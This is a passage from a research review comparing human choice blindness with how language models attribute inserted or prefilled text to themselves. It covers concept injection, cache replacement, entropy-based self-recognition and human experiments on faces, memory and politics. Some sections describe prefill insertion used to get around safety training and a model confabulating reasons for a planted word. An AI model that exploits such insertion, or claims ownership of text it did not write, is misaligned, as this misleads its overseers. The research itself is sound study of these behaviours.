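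In the middle of one of these conversations, about coping with a Holocaust denier, the researchers inserted an apology for finding no information about a software tool called LangChain. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 how likely it was that someone had inserted this message, it answered 100 out of 100. When they only asked it to continue the conversation, it returned to the user's distress and did not mention the message.

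A model's silence is therefore no better evidence of blindness than a participant's. The models' instructions were to "continue the conversation naturally", which discourages interruptions. When asked directly, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both results are limited as evidence about self-attribution. The conversations came from public collections, so the model under test had not written the original assistant messages either. The direct question was whether one message had a different source from the rest. A model can answer that by looking for the odd one out, without knowing what its own writing is like.

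Models sometimes object without being prompted. Claude Opus 4.5 received a conversation in which the assistant boasted of identity theft and other fraud, along with a request to continue. It refused and said that the earlier responses were "not things I would actually say". It gave its character as the reason, and it reached that conclusion from the text in front of it. The researchers also chose this example for its clarity.

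### Whose answer it is

An inserted reply could influence a model simply because it is there, or because the model takes it to be its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared these two possibilities in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, which they asked to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, adding the opinion of a fictitious second model and a figure for that model's accuracy. The opinion agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

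In half of the conditions, Gemma could see its first answer. In the others, the researchers had replaced the answer with "xx", so the model had no memory of it. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the second model disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

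In a further experiment, the researchers told the model that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model departed from the first answer in 33.2% of trials when that answer was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The answer influenced Gemma only when it was labelled as Gemma's own. The opposite would make more sense, because Gemma still has the question and can work out the answer again, so its first attempt adds little new information. A different model might have information that Gemma lacks. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the result to a drive for self-consistency and compare it with choice-supportive bias in people, the tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

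This is the most direct evidence that a model's willingness to stand by an answer depends on whether the record shows the answer as its own. But the evidence covers only true records, because Gemma had given the answer it defended.

In a separate test, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, then falsified the record by replacing the correct answer in the model's turn with the wrong one. The model abandoned the false answer in 74.5% of trials and its real answer in 8.8%. Both figures include trials with advice from the second model, so the label alone does not explain every false answer that the model kept. Still, a model is much less likely to keep a false answer when it can easily check it than when the choice is between indie games and blockbusters, which has no correct answer to check.

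## Whether a language model checks inserted words against what it intended

A model that disowns an inserted word may be comparing the word with the text of the conversation or with an internal state it stored before the word appeared. Researchers have tried to find out which by altering a model's internal states while leaving the conversation unchanged.

### Two ways to disown a word

In one trial, Lindsey gave the model the sentence "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", forced its reply to be "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that.

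A model that worked only from the text would call "bread" an accident, because "frame" is a natural reply and "bread" is not. It would give the same answer if it checked its stored state and had been preparing to say "frame".

Concept injection can test whether a model relies on the text alone or uses its stored state to judge an inserted word, because the injection changes only the stored state. After researchers inject the concept of bread, the model should accept the inserted word "bread" as intended if it uses the stored state, and should still call it a mistake if it relies on the text alone.

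The network can access earlier text only through its stored keys and values. Keys and values from early layers stay close to the words themselves, while those from later layers contain more of the network's interpretation of the words, including its predictions. Lindsey therefore describes a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and looking up a finished intention. A good test has to change the later stages of processing but leave the model able to read the sentence.

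### The "bread" experiment

Lindsey obtained an activation pattern for bread by prompting the model with "Tell me about bread" and recording its activations at the last token before the answer. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The result should represent bread just before the model talks about it.

He added this pattern to the activations at one layer while the model processed the sentence about the painting, stopping before the forced reply. He tried five strengths and a series of layers, and ran the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Claude Sonnet 4 read the first 20 tokens of each answer and judged whether the model claimed to have meant the word.

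Without an injection, models usually called the word an accident. With the matching concept injected, Claude Opus 4.1 did so less often. (Lindsey shows the rates in charts and doesn't give them as numbers.) Three controls help to explain the change:

- **A random concept.** Lindsey injected the pattern for an unrelated word into the same sentence. The matching concept reduced the denials more than this did, so the change doesn't come merely from disturbing the network.
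- **A later injection.** He injected the matching concept into the user's question about the accident instead, after the forced word. This had no similar effect, so it isn't enough for the model to have bread "in mind" when it answers.
- **Copying the sentence.** He asked the model to repeat the sentence under the same injection. At intermediate strengths it could still do so word for word, which means the injection had not simply overwritten the text.

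Lindsey ran the test on nine Claude models released up to August 2025. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many of the others showed smaller ones. He compared the models using each one's best result across all strengths and layers. The best of many noisy results will often look like a small effect even when there is none, so the evidence for the models with smaller effects is weak. The evidence for Opus 4.1 is more convincing because its effect appeared across a range of layers.

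He used only one wording of the prompt, and nobody injects activation patterns into a model in ordinary use. The experiment shows that stored states can affect whether a model says it meant a word, but it doesn't show how often they do so without such interference.

### A reason for saying "bread"

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that the model at first apologized for "bread". After the injection, it said it had meant the word and explained that it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" follows a line about a crooked painting.

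The model then acknowledged that this explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey doesn't count such an answer as an apology, since the model first claimed the word as its own. In his other published example, the model gave a more plausible reason and didn't retract it.

The injection explains why the model said "I meant it", but not why it mentioned a short story. Lindsey planted the concept of bread, not a memory of reading fiction, so the model's reason is a confabulation. It resembles the reasons people give for choosing a photograph they didn't choose, except that here the experimenter falsified a trace rather than the record.

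Using the trace also made the model less accurate. Someone else had typed "bread" and a person reading the transcript would have called it out of place both times, but the model answered correctly only when its internal state was undisturbed.

### What the model might be comparing

Lindsey suggests that some attention heads check whether a reply fits what came before. An attention head is part of a layer that matches the queries of later tokens with the keys of earlier ones. He proposes that the query represents the word in the reply and the key represents the word the network had been preparing. A good match would lead the model to say it meant the word. This is similar to the comparator account of human speech, in which the brain compares a spoken word with a prediction of it.

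Such a check would be useful even if nobody asked the model whether a word was an accident. Tracking whether recent tokens were likely helps a network predict the next ones. It could also help an assistant detect text that a user has inserted to get around its safety training. Lindsey offers this as a guess that fits the results, and he did not identify the attention heads involved.

The injection may instead have worked by changing what the model took the sentence to be about. If the sentence about the painting now seems to involve bread, then "bread" is a reasonable association, and a model that works out its answer afresh would accept it too. The copying control doesn't rule this out, because a model can repeat a sentence correctly and still misjudge its topic. Lindsey took his patterns from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, which makes it more plausible that they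 represent an intention. But the user had also just asked about bread, so the patterns may represent the topic.

The layer at which the injection worked is puzzling on either account. In a separate experiment with the same kind of sentence, Lindsey injected a concept and let the model say which word it was thinking about. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when he injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the network. Injection at that layer did not make the model accept a forced word, and injection slightly past the middle was most effective for that.

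The injection that works best for getting a model to say "bread" is not the one that works best for getting it to claim it meant to say "bread". Lindsey concludes that the two tasks use different mechanisms. The result is also consistent with the model comparing the forced word with something less specific than a planned reply, such as a general topic.

### Replacing the stored question

G. and Lindsey studied inserted openings instead of single words, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wrote eight pairs of requests. In each pair, one request left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). They took the first few words of the model's answer to the specific request, such as "Haggis is", and inserted them at the start of its answer to the open request. Because the model had written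 these words itself, their style could not reveal that they had been inserted.

According to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, there was a 50% chance that somebody else had written the beginning of the model's answer. The model had to answer the request, analyse its response and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". Short insertions reliably led to the verdict "prefilled" in five of the eight domains: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology.

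The researchers then replaced the model's cached keys and values for the user's open request with those computed from "Describe haggis", leaving the cached answer unchanged. The probability of the correct verdict, previously between 0.56 and 0.99, fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and under 0.01 in the other four domains.

The researchers could also make the model disown text it had written. When it answered the open request without any insertion, it correctly said that nobody had written the opening for it. But if it had chosen to write about pizza, for example, and the researchers replaced the cached request with the one about haggis, it said its opening was prefilled. This worked in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to make the replacement, which is a generous count because each domain had several chances. It worked in five domains when they made the replacement at the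 first step.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic in the tokens of the user's request and later compares it with the answer. The model's verdict does depend on the states stored there, but those states also contain the request itself. The researchers replaced them at every layer, including the early ones that stay close to the words, which is much like giving the model a different question. Anyone who saw the request "Describe haggis" would accept an answer that began "Haggis is" and be suspicious of an essay on pizza.

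The tokens in the transcript never changed, but the model could not access the original request once the request's keys and values were replaced. In effect, the replacement altered the record as well as the trace. Lindsey's test with the sentence about the painting is better in this respect, because he checked that the model could still repeat the sentence. Replacing only the later layers of the cache, and then asking the model to repeat the user's request, would make the two experiments easier to compare.

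Before the replacement, the model often suspected an insertion, though haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food" and an outside reader would have little reason to suspect one. The model may have planned to write about something else, or it may have noticed that the opening was abrupt. In a sample answer to an open request about physics, the same model began with "The concept I've chosen to explain", whereas "Haggis is" has no such introduction. A second model that knew Llama's habits might also notice this from the transcript.

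The model's own explanations don't establish whether it checks inserted words against what it intended. In one sample transcript, it correctly said that someone had inserted the opening of its answer about a colour, and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The system prompt had told it to look for unusual phrasing and changes of style. In the replacement experiments, the model's verdict changed even though the style of the answer stayed exactly the same, so style can't explain that change, whatever reason the model gives.

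### Uncertainty as a sign of self-recognition

A model can also respond differently to its own text without saying who wrote it. G. and Lindsey looked for this difference by measuring the model's entropy, which is how uncertain it is about the next token. The median entropy was 0.02 when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continued its own chat answers. It was 1.74 on ordinary web pages, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

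Chat answers and web pages differ in many ways besides authorship, so the researchers also gave five models the same 20 questions and had each model read all the answers. Each model was most certain when reading its own. Because this held for all five, the result can't be explained by one model writing more predictable prose than the others. The gap in certainty between a model's own answers and the other models' answers was 0.1 to 0.4 for the largest models, much smaller than the gap between chat answers and web pages. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

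The effect depends on how developers train a model. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, don't show it. In OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training, it first appeared when the model learned to imitate example answers, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended it to text outside that turn. Neither stage requires a model to practise on its own answers, so a model can learn to recognize its own text without doing so.

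G. and Lindsey also asked the models to play a pirate or a scientist. Each model was still most certain when reading text it had written in the same role. They then had Llama read its own text under different roles, and its entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default assistant.

"Recognition" may be too strong a word for this. People also find it easier to finish the sentences of someone who thinks and writes as they do, without believing that they wrote those sentences themselves. Low entropy shows that the model processes its own text differently, but that is not the same as the model claiming it wrote the text.

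### From surprise to entropy

Text a model has written tends to contain few surprises for it, which may explain why it becomes more certain. G. and Lindsey tested this by appending single tokens to a fixed context. Let *H* be the entropy before the new token, *S* the surprise of that token and Δ*H* the change in entropy after it. They found that

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*.

The fraction (*S* − *H*)/*H* is how much more surprising the token was than expected, relative to the entropy. The number *a* measures how strongly the network reacts to this excess, and *β* is the relative change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

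This example uses invented values for *a* and *β*. Suppose the network gives four possible tokens the probabilities 0.53, 0.37, 0.07 and 0.03, so *H* is about 1.0. Let *a* be 0.2, and let *β* be −0.3 in a chat and 0 elsewhere.

| Probability of the appended token | Surprise | Next entropy in a chat | Next entropy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
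| 0.03 | 3.5 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

For the least likely token in a chat, the excess surprise is (3.5 − 1.0)/1.0 = 2.5. The relative change in entropy is 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the entropy rises from 1.0 to 1.2. A token that was as surprising as expected lowers the entropy from 1.0 to 0.7.

In the real data, *a* was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model reading web pages and the base model reading web pages, while *β* was strongly negative in a chat and close to zero in the other two cases. But the researchers measured the chat effect only at the start of the assistant's reply. The first word often settles how a reply will go, so part of the drop may come from that position rather than from the chat.

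They also found activation patterns that track how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the network's activations towards the patterns for high surprise raised its entropy, and pushing them towards those for low surprise lowered it. Other patterns track entropy itself, but pushing activations along those changed the output by no more than about 0.06. This suggests that the network's measure of surprise determines how certain its predictions are, and that its representation of entropy has little influence.

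Inserted text affects a model even if the model never mentions the insertion. G. and Lindsey put the same opening, such as "Haggis is", after either a request for that specific topic or an open request that let the model choose. After the open request, the opening conflicted with the topic the model would probably have chosen. In all eight domains, the chat model was more uncertain over the next 300 or so tokens when the opening followed the open request. The base model was more uncertain when it followed the specific request.

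### Surprise and the verdict

G. and Lindsey give two reasons to think the model doesn't rely on the same measure of surprise when it answers "prefilled".

Replacing the cached request changed the model's verdict even when the replacement came after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. By then the network had already processed the inserted words and registered how surprising they were, and the replacement did not alter those activations. The model therefore seems to compare the words with what it intended only when it has to give a verdict, rather than retrieving a warning signal it stored earlier.

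At each layer, they also calculated the difference between what the attention heads would pass on with the original request in the cache and with the new one. They split this difference into the part that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy and the remainder. Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect of the replacement.

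This is good evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on the patterns the researchers identified. The network could still represent surprise in another form that their method missed. They tested only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they acknowledge is well behind the leading models, and used only short, simple requests. They don't know what happens in longer tasks, where a model's own words alternate with documents and software output.

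If the two mechanisms are separate, a model could react to an insertion without being able to report it, or report one correctly without having become more uncertain. That might help explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between detecting an insertion and resisting it. But they measured resistance by the model's final answer rather than its entropy, so their result may have a different cause.

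### Direct access or inference

Whether a model that consults its stored states is introspecting depends on how introspection is defined. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a deliberately undemanding definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. The model doesn't need direct access to the state, and it may learn about itself by reading its own output.

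Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation. If anyone could reach the same conclusion from the transcript, the model has no privileged access.

The "bread" experiment is incomplete by this stricter standard. The model's answer changes while the transcript stays the same, which shows that the model uses something an outsider can't see, but not that this makes it more reliable. Without an injection, an outsider can easily tell that "bread" is out of place, and with one, the outsider does better than the model. A fairer test would insert words that fit the context but differ from what the model had been about to say.

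If Lindsey's guess about the mechanism is right, the model compares a word with an earlier state and infers from a match that it meant the word. Readers of the transcript don't have this evidence, but using it is still not the same as having direct access to an intention. Similarly, a person who finds sand in her shoes and concludes that she must have gone to the beach is making an inference, even if nobody else can see the sand.

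*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) shows how hard it is to establish that a model has direct access to its internal states. Lederman and Mahowald told two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether they detected one. In an earlier version of the paper, they also asked the models whether another model had received an injection. For injections at some layers, the models said "yes" far more often about themselves, which Lederman and Mahowald took as evidence of direct access.

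They later found that prompt length could explain the difference, because the question about another model came with a longer text. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it said "yes" about as rarely as it did about the other model. A short question about another model raised the rate of "yes" answers, though it often stayed below the rate for questions about Qwen itself. They are now less confident in their original interpretation.

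Injections can also make a model agree with strange claims. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, but just saying "yes" to a question about its inner states is weak evidence. Lindsey's random-word control partly guards against this problem, since an unrelated concept should make a model about as agreeable as the matching one.

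### Noticing that something is wrong

The models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments often noticed an injected thought without knowing what it was. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but identified at most 13.9%. When it claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people make up reasons for their behaviour.

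A general sense that something is odd can't fully explain Lindsey's result with "bread", where it mattered whether the injected concept matched the forced reply. Such a sense should not make a model more willing to claim one particular word. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to detecting injections and allow that other kinds of self-knowledge may work differently.

They also inserted a word in one experiment, replacing the model's usual first reply to the researcher, "Ok.", with a concept word such as "Bread.", which makes no sense as a reply. When they injected no concept, neither model ever took the odd word as a sign of an injected thought. When they also injected the matching concept, the word helped the models name it more than it helped them detect it. For Qwen, the largest improvement across layers was 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. The models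 thus used the text as a clue to what the thought was about, but relied mostly on something internal to decide whether there was one.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced part of the path from a change inside a model to the model's report of it. They showed three smaller models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token, so the model could not use its own reply as a clue. On average, the models located between 44% and 66% of the injections, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten words.

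A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it reported. When Zou and colleagues redirected the later heads to a different word, the models tended to report that word instead, although the effect was weaker in one of the three models.

The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in a trial run. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, also gave many false alarms. When the words were labeled with digits in a shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

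Critics argue that a model could do this task by detecting anomalies in general, without representing its own states as its own. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the change causes the report through an internal route and the report doesn't merely express the injected concept directly. The disagreement is partly about the definition of introspection. Under either definition, the heads they found respond to injected concepts, and they didn't test whether the same heads compare an inserted word with an intended one.

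Models may also detect injections that they deny. Lederman and Mahowald examined trial runs in which the models denied an injection, and used the activations at each layer to estimate the odds of "yes" over "no". In the middle layers, these odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed the increase.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) brought out some of this hidden ability. Removing the activation patterns that lead a model to refuse requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a pattern trained for the purpose improved it by about 75%. So when a model answers that it detected nothing, the evidence may still be present inside the network, as it sometimes is in people who accept the wrong photograph and later remember which one they chose.

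## Whether a settled choice existed, and how accepting one creates it

A participant who says "I picked this one" can be wrong about her choice only if she made one. She did point at a photograph, but she may have had no preference until the experimenter asked for one. A language model may not have made any choice until someone asks about it.

### Preferences that begin with the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out what they prefer when someone asks them, instead of looking up a preference they already have. One piece of evidence is that their answers depend on the form of the question. When offered one bet with a good chance of winning a little and another with a small chance of winning a lot, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone with a fixed ranking of the two wouldn't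 do both. Nick Chater, who has worked with the Swedish researchers on choice blindness, goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people improvise their beliefs and desires from moment to moment.

Some preferences clearly exist before a choice is made. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) open *Preference change through choice* with an Eddie Izzard sketch in which an Anglican inquisitor offers heretics "cake or death", and joke that this is one of the last safe havens for economists who assume that people have stable preferences. A preference between two strangers' faces, seen for a few seconds, is much more likely to be made up on the spot.

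Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) argue in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* that participants do have preferences between the faces, because they choose consistently when nobody interferes. When participants saw the same pairs a second time, they picked the same face in 93.3% of the trials without a swap. A lack of preferences would make it less surprising that participants accept either face, but the researchers add that anyone who explains missed swaps this way would also have to conclude from the moral survey that half the Swedish population has no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

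The 93.3% probably overstates how settled the preferences were at the start. Before choosing again, participants had held a picture of the chosen face, explained why they liked it and rated it, all of which may have strengthened the preference. In a second experiment, participants only looked for ten seconds at the face they had chosen, and 88.3% of their later choices were the same. That is still far more than the 50% expected from people with no preference.

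A person can be wrong about what she did even if she had no preference. Suppose a participant finds two faces equally attractive and points to the left one at random. If she later says that she picked the one on the right, she is mistaken. The view that people construct their preferences is mainly a problem for claims about why someone chose an option, since there may have been no reason for the choice, and it doesn't affect claims about which option they chose.

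### A secret number

Even when a language model says "I did it", there may be no act for the words to refer to. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint from September 2026, Yakov Shkolnikov tested this on two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with a guessing game. The prompt listed ten numbered options, each a two-digit number, followed by the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." A script then wrote "DONE" in the model's turn. At various points in the game, Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen and measured the probability it gave to each of the ten.

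The models' answers varied across all ten options. Runs that had reached the same point contained identical text, so before the question, nothing inside the model distinguished a run that would end with "7" from one that would end with "3". The difference arose when the software sampled the answer. A model that says "I chose 7" in this game is therefore making the choice at that moment, although it claims to report an earlier one.

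The models reliably reported a secret choice when the system prompt gave them one. When the prompt included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they assigned about 99.9% of their answer probability to option 8. When Shkolnikov asked for the two-digit number instead of its position in the list, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases.

He also let the software sample a choice and left it in the conversation. The models' later preferences matched that choice in about 99% of branches (separate continuations from the same point). The preprint doesn't give the number of branches or separate figures for the two models. When asked to complete the sentence "I chose index N because", the models also named the sampled option. The scoring relied on the number in that sentence, so it shows that the explanations were about the right option but gives little information about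 the reasons. In another version, the system prompt also supplied a reason, that the option was even-numbered, and the models repeated it.

Shkolnikov uses these results to reinterpret a study by Yifan Luo and colleagues (2026), who paused a similar game at different points and asked the model for its secret. The answers changed as the game went on, and Luo's team concluded that the model's belief about its secret had drifted. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the model had only been told to choose, but almost none when the secret was in the context. A model that says 3 early in the game and 7 later may never have believed that either was its secret, and may instead be choosing again each time it is asked.

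The experiment rules out a choice that belongs to one run, but not a leaning that all runs share. If a model strongly favoured option 7, that leaning would exist before the question and show up in most answers. The preferences that Wang and colleagues studied are shared leanings of this kind, so an inserted argument for blockbuster games conflicts with a stable preference in the model. The evidence from G. and Lindsey that models settle on a topic while reading an open request is also consistent with a shared leaning, since all runs that begin with the same request would have it.

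The models also had nowhere to record a choice, because the rules of the game allowed them to reply only with "DONE". A model that reasons before it answers could write a number in its reasoning. That number would be a real choice, which the model could report later if the reasoning stayed in the context. A person can pick 7, remember it and say only "done", but she can also say "done" without picking anything and make up a number when asked.

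### Choosing the rejected face again

A sampled number becomes a choice that the model's later answers follow. Accepting a swapped photograph can do something similar to a person.

Psychologists have long claimed that people like an option more once they have chosen it. In the usual experiment, participants rate some pictures, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them all again, and the ratings of the chosen and rejected pictures move apart. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this can happen even if choosing doesn't change what people like. Their participants gave both sets of ratings before choosing, and the ratings of the pictures they later chose and rejected still moved apart. Someone's choice is evidence of which picture she liked better all along, and her second rating may have measured that preference more accurately than her first.

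Swaps avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which face a participant believes she chose. In the 2013 study by Johansson and colleagues, 40 people each chose between faces in 15 pairs and received the wrong card three times. After explaining each of these choices, they rated the face in their hand and then the other one. They then chose again from all the pairs, without swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

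After a swap, participants picked the face they had first chosen again 56.6% of the time, compared with 93.3% without a swap. In the final ratings, on a ten-point scale, they rated that face an average of 1.2 points higher than the rejected one when there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher when there had been one. Most of that change came from higher ratings for the rejected face.

When participants had shown no sign of noticing the swap, they chose their original face again only 43.8% of the time, and otherwise chose the woman they had first turned down. This figure may exaggerate the effect, since people with weak preferences probably miss more swaps and change their minds more easily. Comparing all swapped trials with all unswapped ones is fairer because it doesn't depend on what people noticed.

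People might also come to like the rejected face because they spend longer looking at it. Johansson and colleagues tested this with another 40 people. Half did the same swap task without the ratings, and picked their original face again in 61.6% of swapped trials and 83.3% of unswapped ones. The other half looked at one of the two faces for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. They stayed with their original choice in 78.3% of trials after looking at the rejected face and 88.3% after looking at the chosen one.

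The results show only that extra viewing time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the researchers conclude that it cannot be the mechanism. The drop was about 22 percentage points with a swap and 10 points with viewing alone, and each percentage comes from only 60 trials by 20 people, so looking longer at the rejected face may account for some of the effect.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, raised another objection. Participants in the earlier study always rated the supposedly chosen face first, and people who want to save effort might give the first face a higher rating. That rating could then influence everything afterwards. But this effect can't explain the lower consistency in the second experiment by Johansson and colleagues, because participants gave no ratings in it.

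Taya and colleagues moved all the ratings to a separate task. Thirty-two people in Singapore chose between faces in 20 pairs on a computer. For ten pairs they only chose, for five they also explained their choice in writing, and for the other five they explained the face they had rejected, which was presented as their choice. About six minutes later they rated the faces individually in random order, and 25 of them did so again online after an average of 16 days. The table shows how far these 25 people rated the chosen face above the rejected one, in standardized units.

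| Type of trial | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their own choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, explaining a choice strengthened people's preference for whichever face they believed they had chosen. Two weeks later, the difference between the types of trial had disappeared. Even on the same day, the swap only weakened the original preference. On average, people still rated the face they had really chosen more highly. They reversed their ranking in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

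Taya and colleagues also compared swaps that people noticed with swaps they missed. The original preference was weaker after missed swaps (0.22) than after noticed ones (0.52), but this comparison covered only 60 trials from 12 people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Remembering a different film

An accepted answer can also affect what people later say they witnessed. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Participants then marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses". While they were busy with the next page or chatting, an experimenter altered three of each participant's answers by peeling off stickers and changing the answers underneath. Each participant then went over ten of their answers with a second experimenter, who asked them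 to describe and justify what they remembered. Finally, they answered a new questionnaire, with questions such as "Does the older man wear glasses?"

Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, usually by saying that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. When they accepted an altered answer, they later gave an answer closer to the false one 68% of the time, whereas they changed only 19% of the answers that had not been altered. The false answer still had some influence when they corrected it on the spot. In 64% of these corrections, the new mark was closer to the false answer than the original had been, and only 17% matched the original exactly.

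The 68% includes people who moved from a definite answer to "don't know", so it doesn't mean that two thirds of participants remembered something false. It also leaves out two of the six altered statements, which were ambiguous, and everyone who suspected tampering. As with the faces, people may have accepted alterations mainly where their memory was already poor.

It is also unclear whether the memories themselves changed. Participants answered the final questionnaire immediately after the discussion, so they may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told the experimenter. Stille and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a different format and asking participants to recall the film, and they note that nearly everyone had been willing to correct at least one answer face to face. They still accept that their results can't establish a lasting change in memory.

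Results from other eyewitness experiments conflict. Stille and colleagues describe one by Sagana and colleagues in which people picked a culprit from a set of photographs, saw a different photograph presented as their pick, and chose again 24 hours later. Only two of the 37 changed their choice, and neither switched to the substituted photograph. But participants in Sagana and colleagues' experiments had accepted few swaps or none, so there was little opportunity for accepting a swap to affect later choices. In an online study by Cochran and colleagues, 54% of the people who missed the swap later picked a different suspect, and 57% of those, or about three in ten of everyone who missed it, picked in line with the swap.

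### Political answers a week later

Choice blindness also occurs with political opinions, which should be harder to change than impressions of a stranger's face. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish general election campaign and then asked how they intended to vote. Participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of them accepted the overall political score that the researchers had falsified. Afterwards, 48% (±9.2 points) were willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, compared with at most 10% of voters in polls at the time.

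Being willing to consider switching one's vote is much less than switching it, and the polls had surveyed people whose answers nobody had altered. Washington Monthly's *How Persuadable Are Voters* (2013) called the result striking but questioned whether anything in real politics resembles the manipulation. The study also can't show whether the change lasted, because the researchers told participants about the trick soon afterwards.

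Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, therefore waited about a week before telling participants that some of their answers had been changed. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with twelve proposals on health care, education and the environment. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read each answer aloud and said whether it meant they agreed. The others also had to explain why. Everyone rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

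Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. The table shows how often their later ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answers.

| Original answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
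| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

People who accepted an altered answer had been less confident of their original one, so some of them might have changed sides anyway. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem. On a 100-millimetre scale, altered answers moved about 12 millimetres further towards the other side within minutes. After a week, roughly 5 millimetres of the difference remained in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The average effect on political opinions was small but lasted at least a week, even though half the alterations had failed.

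Among accepted answers, attitudes shifted about 10 millimetres more within minutes when people had given reasons than when they had only confirmed the answer. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that confabulated arguments help to change attitudes. This is plausible, but people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, about 55% compared with 45%. They may therefore have accepted a different set of answers, such as those on which they were easiest to persuade. When the researchers included all altered answers, giving reasons made no clear difference. Among accepted answers, how long people talked also made no difference, although it ranged from 36 seconds to over four minutes.

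The political study found an effect after one week and the Singapore study found none after two. The studies also differ in subject, size and whether people explained themselves aloud or in writing, so the results don't show which of these differences matters. Participants in the political study had also rated the proposals a few minutes after the alteration, so by the end of the week many of them had themselves given an answer on the new side, in addition to the altered one.

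### Owning an answer

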